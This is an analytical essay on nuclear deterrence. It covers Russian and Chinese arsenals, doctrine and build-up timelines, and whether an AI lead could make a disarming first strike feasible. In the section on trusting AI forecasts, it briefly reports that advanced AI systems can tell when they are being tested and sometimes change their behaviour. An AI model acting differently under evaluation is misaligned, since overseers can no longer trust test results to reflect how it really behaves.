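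Many of the delays come from Russia's break with Ukraine. Ukrainian companies built the Voevoda and helped maintain it until 2014, when they cut ties with Russia after it annexed Crimea. Starchak (2026) says in *For Putin, Increasing Russia’s Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad’s Modernization* that Russia then had to develop a heavy missile almost from scratch. The factory that makes Sarmat received 18 billion roubles in 2015, about $300 million at the time, and still hasn't finished the modernisation due by 2019. Starchak thinks deploying even 30 launchers could take ten years.

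The delay matters because Sarmat is mostly a replacement for the Voevoda. Russia's 40 or so remaining Voevodas can carry 400 warheads, more than a third of what all its land-based missiles can carry. If they wear out before the Sarmats arrive, Russia will be less able to overwhelm a defence.

Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile has failed in nearly a dozen tests, and an attempt to recover one from the sea killed seven people. Putin announced a successful test in 2023. In August, The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported that Russia's two missile-tracking aircraft had flown to an Arctic test site. Analysts have found a possible base north of Moscow, but fewer than half its launcher garages were complete in March.

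Poseidon was not operational in March 2026 either, although Russia had tested it again the previous October. One submarine that can carry it has been in service since 2022, and a second, the Khabarovsk, was undergoing sea trials in August, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). Each can reportedly carry six torpedoes, so the two could carry 12. Russia plans to base both in Kamchatka, so the United States would have only one port to watch.

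Russia's less publicised forces do far more to protect its second strike than the torpedo and the nuclear-powered missile. It has replaced all its Soviet-era mobile missiles and now has about 180 mobile Yars launchers, which together can carry 540 warheads. At least five mobile missile divisions have a laser called Peresvet, possibly for blinding satellites. Russia also has three missiles that apparently carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, as a backup way to send launch orders.

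### Russian doctrine and the end of New START

Russia's published nuclear doctrine from 2020 allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. The 2024 version requires only that the attack critically threaten the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data showing a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across its border. Kristensen and colleagues think the war in Ukraine probably prompted these changes, and say it is unclear whether the military has changed its actual plans.

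Two other conditions apply directly to a disarming strike. Russia may use nuclear weapons when it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, or when an adversary's actions against critical facilities would disrupt its nuclear response. The second condition appears broad enough to cover a cyberattack on command systems, so an attacker who used one to delay Russia's response could provoke the retaliation it wanted to prevent.

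New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but an American official rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Russian officials said they would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. This is hard to check because Russia stopped sharing data in 2022.

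If the limits collapse, Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent by adding stored ones to weapons it already has. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that this would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for land-based missiles. The extra warheads would help to overwhelm midcourse and terminal defences, but would do much less against boost-phase interceptors or a strike that destroyed the missiles on the ground.

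The United States can add warheads too. Lieber and Press (2023) argue in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* that American planners, who aim only at military targets, will want one to two thousand more warheads as China's arsenal grows. Lieber and Press expect Russia and China to respond in turn. Steps that restore one country's second strike can therefore give its rival a reason to expand its own arsenal.

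### China's larger arsenal

For decades, China kept a small arsenal and relied on an attacker being unsure whether it could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons. In 2020, the Pentagon estimated the stockpile in the low 200s. By 2026, it had roughly tripled to about 620 warheads, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

The most visible change is in China's northern deserts, where the country has been building 320 silos in three fields since March 2020. Elsewhere, it is adding 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles in the three fields, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of loading on that scale in commercial satellite images.

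China's new silos are vulnerable to accurate missiles because an attacker knows where they are, but destroying them would use up many of the attacker's warheads. At two warheads per silo, an attack on the three fields would take 640 warheads, and at three per silo it would take 960. Even the larger attack would fit within the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed, but it would leave the United States only 590 for every other target in China and for deterring Russia. If the attacker couldn't tell which silos held missiles, it would have to hit the empty ones as well.

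Corruption weakened this protection. American intelligence reportedly found silo lids that would have prevented missiles from launching properly. Satellite images from spring 2024 show covers over more than 30 silos in one field, probably for repairs. An attacker that knew about the faulty lids could have left those silos out of its strike. A rival's silos can therefore look much more effective in satellite images than they are.

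China has also improved its mobile missiles. It has about 28 launchers for the DF-41, which can carry up to three warheads. The DF-31 has a newer vehicle that drives better off road. The DF-41 entered service in 2020, but its development began in the late 1990s, before the United States left the ABM Treaty.

China has made slower progress at sea. Its six missile submarines are Type 094s, and by one estimate the first were about a hundred times as loud as the quietest Russian or American submarines. China's next submarine, the Type 096, should be quieter, but it is behind schedule. The Pentagon describes Chinese patrols as "near-continuous", yet satellite images from 8 March 2026 show all six in port or at a shipyard.

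The newer JL-3 missile has a range of about 10,000 kilometres, which lets these submarines hit the north-western United States from defended waters in the north. They still can't hit the American mainland from the South China Sea, near their main base.

In 2021 China tested an orbital bombardment system, which carries a weapon part of the way around the Earth in orbit and then slows it so that it falls towards its target. The weapon, a glide vehicle, travelled about 40,000 kilometres in more than 100 minutes and came close to its target. Like Sarmat, such a system could approach the United States from the south. Nothing suggests that China has deployed it yet.

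### How large will China's arsenal become?

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It once projected about 1,500 by 2035, but that figure has not appeared in its reports since 2022, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In its latest report, the Pentagon says production has slowed. Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation can match the Pentagon's estimate of the current stockpile only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

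Some analysts think these figures are too low. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as saying that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Older American forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, about twice the number the Pentagon later reported.

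China's supply of fissile material is a more reliable guide to the future size of its arsenal than either record. Its stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium are probably enough for about 1,000 warheads. To add another thousand by 2035, it would have to produce more, and outsiders would have some chance of seeing the reactors and reprocessing plants it needed.

### No first use and launch on warning

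China says it will not use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and repeated this in a white paper in late 2025. Chinese officials have privately suggested an exception for a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces. The Pentagon thinks China might also use nuclear weapons first if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened the Communist Party's hold on power.

The Pentagon also believes China is moving to launch on warning, which Chinese writings call an "early warning counterstrike". The new silos hold solid-fuelled missiles, which can launch quickly. China probably had five early warning satellites by early 2025, and its missile forces practise responding to an incoming attack. In a 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would hit it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of an evacuation. The published account doesn't say whether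 the unit's missiles were nuclear.

Kristensen and colleagues doubt that this adds up to a new policy. China could want the same equipment just to be able to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis. They also believe China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, and that recent purges of senior officers make its leaders less likely to hand the warheads over in peacetime. A missile can't launch on half an hour's warning if its warhead is in a depot, so for now launch on warning would probably work only after a crisis had given China time to fit the warheads. Much of the force would be unready for a surprise attack in peacetime.

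The two policies are compatible in principle, because China would fire only after an enemy had launched. But if China fired on a false warning, it would be the first to use nuclear weapons.

### Did American weapons cause the build-ups?

Both governments present their forces as defensive. Several Western scholars accept much of this in China's case. Taylor Fravel, Henrik Hiim and Magnus Trøan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that American strategy was fuelling the growth of China's arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues think China built the silos for several reasons, including protection against a first strike and against missile defences, readiness, national prestige and its wish to be a world-class military power.

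China's weapons offer some evidence of its motives. The silo fields lie beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that planners were worried about a non-nuclear disarming strike. Early warning satellites and an orbital weapon also make sense for a country worried about its ability to retaliate. The DF-26 missile fits this explanation less well. China has about 300 launchers for it, with perhaps 100 nuclear warheads, and its range of 4,000 kilometres covers Guam but not the American mainland. The Pentagon thinks it would suit a low-yield warhead. It would be more useful in a war over Taiwan than for overcoming the defences of American cities.

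Chinese doctrine also gives nuclear weapons a role in "strategic counterbalance". Kristensen and colleagues, citing the political scientist Tong Zhao, think this may mean that China wants to offset American military advantages and believes nuclear weapons help to shape the global balance of power. If so, reassurance about missile defence would slow the build-up but not stop it.

Russia's motives are at least as mixed. DW's *Putin pledges stronger Russia in election run-up* quotes an analyst who saw the 2018 speech as a demand for recognition as an equal world power. Coalson and Schreck (2018) point out in *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* that it was also an election-year address. The Arms Control Association cites the nuclear policy expert Nikolai Sokov, who said the military wanted Sarmat in order to preserve competition between Russia's two missile design plants.

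Starchak goes further and argues that Putin mainly wants an advantage over the West. A huge torpedo does seem excessive as an answer to a few dozen interceptors, which Russia could already overwhelm with its existing missiles. But Kristensen and colleagues also find that Russian leaders have long been convinced that American missile defence will become a real threat. Fear of that future defence could have justified the torpedo to people who also wanted it for prestige.

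A country's reasons for building nuclear forces matter less to an attacker than the forces themselves, since a silo built for prestige takes as many warheads to destroy as one built out of fear. But the reasons help predict whether the country will keep building. A government that fears losing its second-strike capability should build faster as the threat grows, while one that mainly wants status may stop once its arsenal is large enough to provide it.

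### Reactions to Golden Dome and AI

In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement calling the Golden Dome plan deeply destabilising. Both were already working on ways to attack satellites. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. A year later, a satellite apparently linked to the project seemed to be spinning out of control. China reportedly tested a space-based interceptor in October 2026, which suggests that China may copy parts of the American system as well as try to defeat it.

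Neither Russia nor China seems to have said publicly how it expects AI to affect the survival of its nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute describes growing uncertainty about how far countries are building AI into their nuclear command systems. Some Russian plans anticipate better sensors. The head of the bureau that designs Russia's submarines said the next generation would be stealthier, make more use of robotics and be able to disorient enemy forces. Those submarines would not start replacing the current ones until about 2037.

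### How long the answers took

Nobody outside the two governments knows exactly when they decided to respond, so the table gives two estimates of how long each response took. One counts from 2002 and may be too long, because some programmes may have started later or for other reasons. The other counts from the first clear sign of work and is probably too short, because secret research is likely to have come earlier.

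| Weapon | Time from 2002 until it entered service | Time from the first clear sign of work |
|---|---|---|
| Avangard | 17 years | about 13 years |
| Sarmat | at least 24 years | at least 8 years |
| Burevestnik | over 24 years, not yet in service | over 8 years |
| Poseidon | over 24 years, not yet in service | over 8 years |
| DF-41 | 18 years | over 20 years |
| Chinese silo fields | about 23 years for the first 100 missiles | under 6 years |

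The sign for Avangard is a report of a new manoeuvring warhead in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of*, from around 2006, though the warhead may have belonged to another programme. The sign for Sarmat is its first ejection test, which nonproliferation.eu's *Launches updates* (2026) places in December 2017. Putin's speech is the sign for Burevestnik and Poseidon.

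New kinds of weapon have therefore taken well over a decade, and the most exotic ones still aren't ready. China's silos went much faster because they mostly needed concrete, labour and a missile that already existed. Both countries were under fairly little pressure, since neither faced a defence that could have stopped its retaliation, so these figures may overstate how long a frightened government would take. Sanctions, the loss of Ukrainian suppliers and the demands of the war have also lengthened Russia's timelines.

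States can respond faster still by changing how they use existing weapons. After a Ukrainian drone attack destroyed at least seven Tu-95 bombers in June 2025, Russia moved most of its remaining Tu-95s to Ukrainka, an air base in its Far East. This put them much further from Ukraine, but having them together at one base would make them an easier target for American missiles.

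## What if AI progress outpaces a rival's ability to adapt?

Russia and China have taken from about six years to more than twenty to respond to American weapons, and so far that has been fast enough. According to the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, this is partly because no single advance in missiles came suddenly enough to overturn deterrence. If the United States had acquired a fully developed long-range missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, both sides would have been tempted to strike first. A large lead in AI might create a similar gap.

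On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly the threatened state adapts. If the advantage arrives before the state has adapted, the state faces a window of vulnerability in which its second strike isn't secure.

The length of the window also depends on when the rival notices. If the leader takes L years to field a capability, and the rival notices after N years and takes R more to respond, the window lasts N + R − L years. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile defence takes four years to build. A rival that notices after one year and needs two more to add missiles is ready a year early, so no window opens. If instead the capability is new software that takes three months to deploy, and the rival notices after 18 months and needs six more to respond, the window lasts 21 months, mostly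 because the rival was slow to notice.

A disarming strike requires a rival's submarines, mobile launchers and command systems to be vulnerable at the same time. If each were vulnerable a third of the time, independently of the others, all three would be vulnerable together only about 4 per cent of the time. But a general lead in AI might make them all vulnerable at once.

### The argument that the leader would win

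Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that what has kept a disarming strike out of reach is mostly expense, not physics. The argument has four steps:

1. By the mid-2030s, AI automates most of the engineering and office work in aerospace. This doesn't require better robots.
2. The cost of developing and making military hardware falls about tenfold.
3. The cost-exchange ratio turns in the leader's favour, because a rival without comparable AI still pays the old price for its missiles.
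4. The leader can then afford radar and lidar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors at the same time, and builds them before the rival can respond.

In an earlier post, Pimpale estimated that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into a workable first strike.

### Can AI do the engineering?

The best evidence on the first step comes from AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help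 from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI has reported similar progress. In October its agents finished without human help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set out a plan to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warned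 that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures of activity.

The mid-2030s now looks late for software, but hardware is less certain. In the longer post, Pimpale conceded that AI was still poor at visual and physical reasoning, and blamed a shortage of training data that developers could pay to fix. The newer article cites a 2021 index by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues. The index puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate, but it doesn't measure savings.

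### Would costs fall tenfold?

To estimate the savings, Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of their spending. Sales, legal and administrative work took another 21 to 22 per cent, and making and flying the rockets took the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made the first two categories free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. To reduce total costs tenfold, AI would also have to cut the cost of making and flying the rockets by two-thirds to four-fifths.

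More generally, if a share c of the cost is intellectual labour and AI makes that labour s times cheaper, the new cost is the old cost multiplied by (1 − c) + c/s.

| Share of cost that is intellectual labour | Total saving if that labour becomes ten times cheaper | If it becomes free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 70% | 2.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 10-fold |

Pimpale reasonably replies that the price of bought-in parts includes the work of the supplier's engineers. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, though its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for design and testing. Intellectual labour's true share of the cost is therefore higher than the launch companies' accounts suggest. But star trackers are expensive partly because suppliers sell few of them, so the price of each includes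 a large share of the development cost. A country that ordered them by the thousand would pay less for each, even without advanced AI.

Construction costs are harder to cut. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the price of an American ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million. Its silo costs another $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, and would hardly get cheaper. The combined cost would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, a less than fourfold reduction. Pimpale suggests keeping several interceptors at each site to share the expense.

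The estimate for interceptors in orbit depends even more on its assumptions. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, if each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000 and launch costs $100 a kilogram. Pimpale puts the current launch price at $1,600 a kilogram, which would raise the cost of launching them from $10 billion to $160 billion. If each interceptor also cost $1.3 million, a deliberately low figure from Lair and colleagues, the total would be $290 billion. The United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence, so it could still pay that over several years, but this would be one of several such projects.

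### Would the rival's costs stay the same?

Pimpale illustrates the third step with an interceptor whose price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while an enemy missile still costs $1 million. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal. It would also leave the two sides' costs roughly equal in the earlier example, where the United States had to spend about $1.1 billion to counter one more $100 million Chinese missile. If American costs fell tenfold and Chinese costs didn't change, the United States would still have to spend about $110 million to counter that missile.

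A leader might not have to win that exchange, because a defence against the few missiles that survive a first strike can be much smaller. The ratio still matters, since every missile the rival hides successfully is one more the defence must stop.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the rival's costs don't fall. In 2026, Pimpale estimated that the United States led China in AI by about seven months and thought the lead could easily reverse. Suppose AI makes weapons ten times cheaper over five years, at a steady rate, and the rival gets the same savings after a delay. With a seven-month delay, the rival pays about 1.3 times as much as the leader at any moment. With a three-year delay, it pays about four times as much. It would pay the full ten times as much only if the delay reached five years.

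If AI doubled the leader's pace of progress while the rival's stayed the same, a seven-month lead would grow in three years to 43 months, measured at the rival's pace. There is some sign that developers are speeding up at different rates. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the speedup falls from about 2 for Anthropic to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, which suggests that the industry as a whole has sped up less.

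On the other hand, secrets leak when researchers change jobs, and Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers trained models on its models' outputs. Pimpale expects governments to clamp down on such leaks once they treat AI as a matter of national security. Russia has no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects its armed forces to depend on freely available models that are several years old. The assumption of unchanged costs is therefore much more plausible for Russia than for China.

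Even a rival without advanced AI can build some protection at little disadvantage, because silos, tunnels, netting and decoy lorries require mostly manual labour and materials, whose costs AI research reduces least. China also has more industrial capacity than the United States, as Pimpale points out, so a shortage of factories might limit what the United States gains from a lead in software.

### From faster research to finished weapons

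AI companies already show that thinking can speed up far more than a project as a whole. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asked how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. In Cotra's simple model, researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in the search for better methods, so labour that is nine times as fast speeds up the search only threefold (the square root of nine). Better methods are also only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, and they get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra concludes that doubling overall progress may have required researchers to work about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally.

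A weapons programme has to wait for flight tests, factories and launches rather than for computing power. If these matter as much as engineering, the same model implies that engineers working ten times as fast would finish a ten-year programme in a little over three years. The gain is smaller if the stages must follow one another. If five years of design come before five years of testing and production, speeding up the design tenfold still leaves a programme of five and a half years. These rough figures suggest that a tenfold gain in software might become a twofold or threefold gain in hardware.

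Pimpale's 100,000 orbital interceptors would weigh 100,000 tonnes. A rocket able to carry 100 tonnes would have to fly 1,000 times to launch them, or almost once a day for three years. If the interceptors lasted five years, replacing them would take another 200 flights a year. Pimpale accepts that launch rates and production lines, rather than design, would determine how soon a missile defence was ready, and that mass production depends on practical knowledge that AI may not be able to automate.

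Robots could loosen these limits. Pimpale's cost estimates don't assume their use, and a country whose machines could build more factories might eventually expand production very quickly. It would still have to build the first ones at roughly today's speed, and other countries would see them.

### What the rival would see

This visibility is central to Winter-Levy and Lalwani's reply. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said that other states could see a rival filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, and would have time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that even if Golden Dome took only three years to build, as the Trump administration optimistically estimates, a rival would have time to build more warheads or sabotage the unfinished system.

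Many of the responses are also simple. Winter-Levy stressed that a threatened state doesn't need to be at the technological frontier to protect its weapons. It can use decoys or drive its launchers faster. Pimpale thinks a country could cover remote roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric in weeks or months, and that this would hide its launchers from both radar and camera satellites. The leader might then launch satellites that detect engine exhaust seeping through the covers, and the rival might seal its tunnels or switch to electric launchers. Pimpale expects the side with better AI to get through these rounds of countermeasures faster. In this example, though, the leader needs a new satellite constellation to counter covers made of mesh and fabric.

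Winter-Levy also argues that armed forces absorb technology slowly. They have to test it, rewrite their doctrine and retrain their people without alarming the rival into striking first. But bureaucracy slows the rival too, and Winter-Levy names slow governments as one cause of windows of vulnerability. The delay probably hurts the leading state more, because a disarming strike requires every part of a new system to work, whereas the rival may only have to keep a few submarines at sea.

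Winter-Levy conceded an important exception. The United States could use AI to get more out of the images and signals it already collects, without new satellites or factories, and other states might never find out. This could help most in finding mobile launchers, but it might also pick out faint submarine noises in old and new recordings.

Better analysis alone can't recover something the sensors never recorded, and it can't shoot down a missile. An advantage that stayed hidden from the rival would therefore have to work without a large missile defence, and the strike would have to be nearly perfect.

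A rival might also underestimate how far ahead the leader was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had continued at its old rate, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. Even inspectors can be late to recognize progress. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. A foreign intelligence service would normally have less access than METR did.

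### A few months, three years or ten years

If AI produced a military advantage within a few months, the leader could use only the sensors and weapons it already had. It might analyse images faster, process sonar better or find new ways into a command network. The rival wouldn't have time to build much either, but it could send out more submarines and launchers, change their routines and use older radios. A country that hadn't noticed the advantage would be in the most danger, especially if it kept much of its nuclear force unready in peacetime, as China seems to. The United States might suddenly be able to destroy much more of such a force than before. A sudden advantage would be much less likely to give the leader a disarming strike it could trust against a country with submarines at sea.

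Three years is the most favourable period for Pimpale's argument. It might be long enough for a leader with automated factories to launch thousands of radar satellites and a first layer of interceptors, but too short for a rival to produce a new class of submarine. The rival could still build more of its existing missiles, dig silos and tunnels, and prepare to attack the satellites. China's new silo fields show that such work can be done fairly quickly. But if the rival spent two of the three years deciding whether the threat was real, it might have time for little more than dispersal and decoys. North Korea would be in danger sooner than Russia or China, because the leader could monitor its roads and intercept its few surviving missiles with a much smaller system.

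Over ten years, a rival has time to build new submarines and a much larger arsenal, as countries have done before. The outcome then depends more on whether the gap in AI lasts. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time, which helps only if it can develop or deploy advanced AI of its own. On this view, the United States probably couldn't disarm China, whose own AI would help it keep improving its forces. Russia would become steadily more vulnerable unless a country such as China supplied it with chips and models, and the smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm.

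The conclusion about China is persuasive as long as its AI stays within a year or so of America's. The conclusion about Russia is less certain, because old submarines, tunnels and mobile launchers would still force an attacker to search large areas. But Russia has usually taken well over a decade to field a new kind of weapon. If the country leading in AI could design and build new sensors every three years, Russia would face several generations of sensors before its first new weapon was ready.

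## Would a leader act on a disarming capability, and would its rival wait?

Suppose the leading country in AI gained, for a few years, the ability to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Its president would have to believe the capability was real before using it, and might prefer to extract concessions by threatening to use it. The rival might decide to act before the leading country was ready.

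### The American monopoly and after

The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 until August 1949, and some prominent people wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any potential enemy's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Such proposals continued after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that the United States might start a war to secure peace. A week later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for advocating a preventive attack.

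President Truman rejected preventive war, and the weakness of the American arsenal was one good reason. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. In May 1949, the military's Harmon report estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, made the same objection and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that American leaders did not want another war or the blame for starting one, and doubted the public would tolerate such an attack.

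The monopoly also won the United States few visible concessions. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and the success of the airlift explains the end of the blockade at least as well as the bombers do. The monopoly may have deterred an attack on Western Europe, but only if Stalin wanted to launch one.

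President Eisenhower had a far larger arsenal and took the idea of preventive war more seriously. In 1953 he wrote privately that an endless arms race might force the country to consider starting a war at the best moment. In the summer of 1954 he asked senior officers what anyone would do, after winning, with a ruined and starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of that year his government had formally ruled out preventive war.

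Kennedy came closer than any other president to having a usable disarming strike, during the Berlin crisis of 1961. That September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, worked out a plan for a surprise attack by a few dozen bombers, but Kennedy did not use it. The plan had a fair chance of success, but a handful of surviving weapons could have killed millions of Americans, and many of the missiles aimed at Western Europe would probably have survived.

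The United States then tried to benefit from its superiority by publicising it. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that American forces could do as much damage after a Soviet first strike as the Soviet Union could by striking first. Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for settling the status of Berlin four days earlier, so the speech cannot have caused that concession. The following year he sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for the inferiority that Gilpatric had exposed.

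These cases show that leaders can decline to use a large nuclear advantage, but they are weak evidence about what a leader would do with an advantage from AI. In the 1940s the United States had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have retaliated by occupying Western Europe. In 1961 the United States had plenty of bombs but could not be sure of finding every Soviet one. A country far ahead in AI might have strong conventional forces, good intelligence and a missile defence all at once, and no president has had to decide whether to attack with that combination. Three presidents are also too few to show how every leader would behave.

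### Believing an untested machine

On the podcast, Lalwani imagined telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe that claim. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much doubt matters. A first strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the loss from striking whether or not it succeeds.

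Suppose, with invented figures, that the attacker would lose 20 cities if the strike failed, and would suffer other losses equal to one city whether or not it succeeded. With a 99 per cent chance of success, winning would have to be worth at least 1.2 cities for the expected gain to match the expected loss. With a 90 per cent chance it would have to be worth 3.3 cities, and with an even chance, 22. Now suppose the AI's estimate is 99 per cent, but the president thinks there is a one in five chance that the estimate is wrong and the true odds are even. The overall chance of success falls to 89 per cent, and winning would have to be worth 3.5 cities, almost three times as much as before.

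A cleverer AI could not easily remove this doubt. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that a disarming strike would combine thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. An AI could forecast the outcome, but it would be very hard to tell whether its forecast was any better than a human one. Trials on smaller problems might not settle this either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that advanced AI systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

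If the president became certain of success, D would drop out of the formula, leaving only I, which includes the moral wrong of killing people who had not attacked, the anger of other countries, and the fallout and possible climate effects of hundreds of nuclear explosions. Allies could also suffer heavily, since a strike that destroyed every missile able to reach the United States might miss shorter-range ones aimed at Europe or Japan. Smaller, more accurate warheads would reduce the deaths and fallout, so advances that made a strike more likely to work could also weaken the moral and environmental case against it.

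Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely because few leaders would consider the gains worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis. Suppose the president thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival is about to attack and destroy 20 cities. Waiting has an expected loss of six cities. A strike with a 90 per cent chance of success has an expected loss of three, counting one for the strike itself and two for the risk of failure. A president with nothing to gain from war might therefore strike to avoid a larger loss. The rival could reason the same way, and each side's fear would give the other more reason to fear an attack.

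### What a threat could win without a strike

A leader who would never order a disarming strike might still benefit from being able to. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country able to disarm all its rivals could demand tribute or annex territory. The threat would not have to be very believable. If a rival expected to lose 100 cities in a strike, and thought that refusing a demand carried a 3 per cent chance of a strike, it should prefer to give up anything worth less than three cities.

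This is the best argument that a disarming capability would matter politically even if nobody used it. But the leader would have to convince its rival that the capability existed. If the leader proved that it could track the rival's submarines, the rival would learn which ones were exposed and perhaps how. If the leader kept its methods secret, the rival might think it was bluffing. The threat would be most useful when the rival could confirm the danger but could not counter it quickly, as with a large missile defence already in orbit.

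A weaker state could also make threats. Goldstein and Salib describe one that hides a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threatens to cause a nuclear winter by detonating them there. Missile defences could not stop this, because the weapons would not be delivered by missile. But carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so the leading state might not believe it.

A rival that gave in could not be sure the demands would stop. If it expected them to grow as the leader grew stronger, it would have reason to resist early.

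### Why the weaker state might fight first

Fearon described this difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. But a settlement may have to last beyond a shift in power, and the side getting stronger cannot bind itself to honour it afterwards. Powell showed that bargaining can break down in this way even if neither side is mistaken about the other.

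For example, suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 points. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 30 points from the war whether it wins or not. Fighting is therefore worth 20 points to each on average, and both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than that.

The leader then gains a disarming capability that would let it win a war 95 per cent of the time and lose only 5 points in the fighting. War is now worth 90 points to it, so the rival can expect to keep no more than 10. Today, before it has the capability, the leader would gladly promise to leave its rival 40 points, because peace on those terms is worth 60 to it and an immediate war only 20. But once it has the capability, keeping the promise would leave it 30 points worse off than going to war. A rival that foresees this should fight today for 20 points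 instead of waiting for at most 10.

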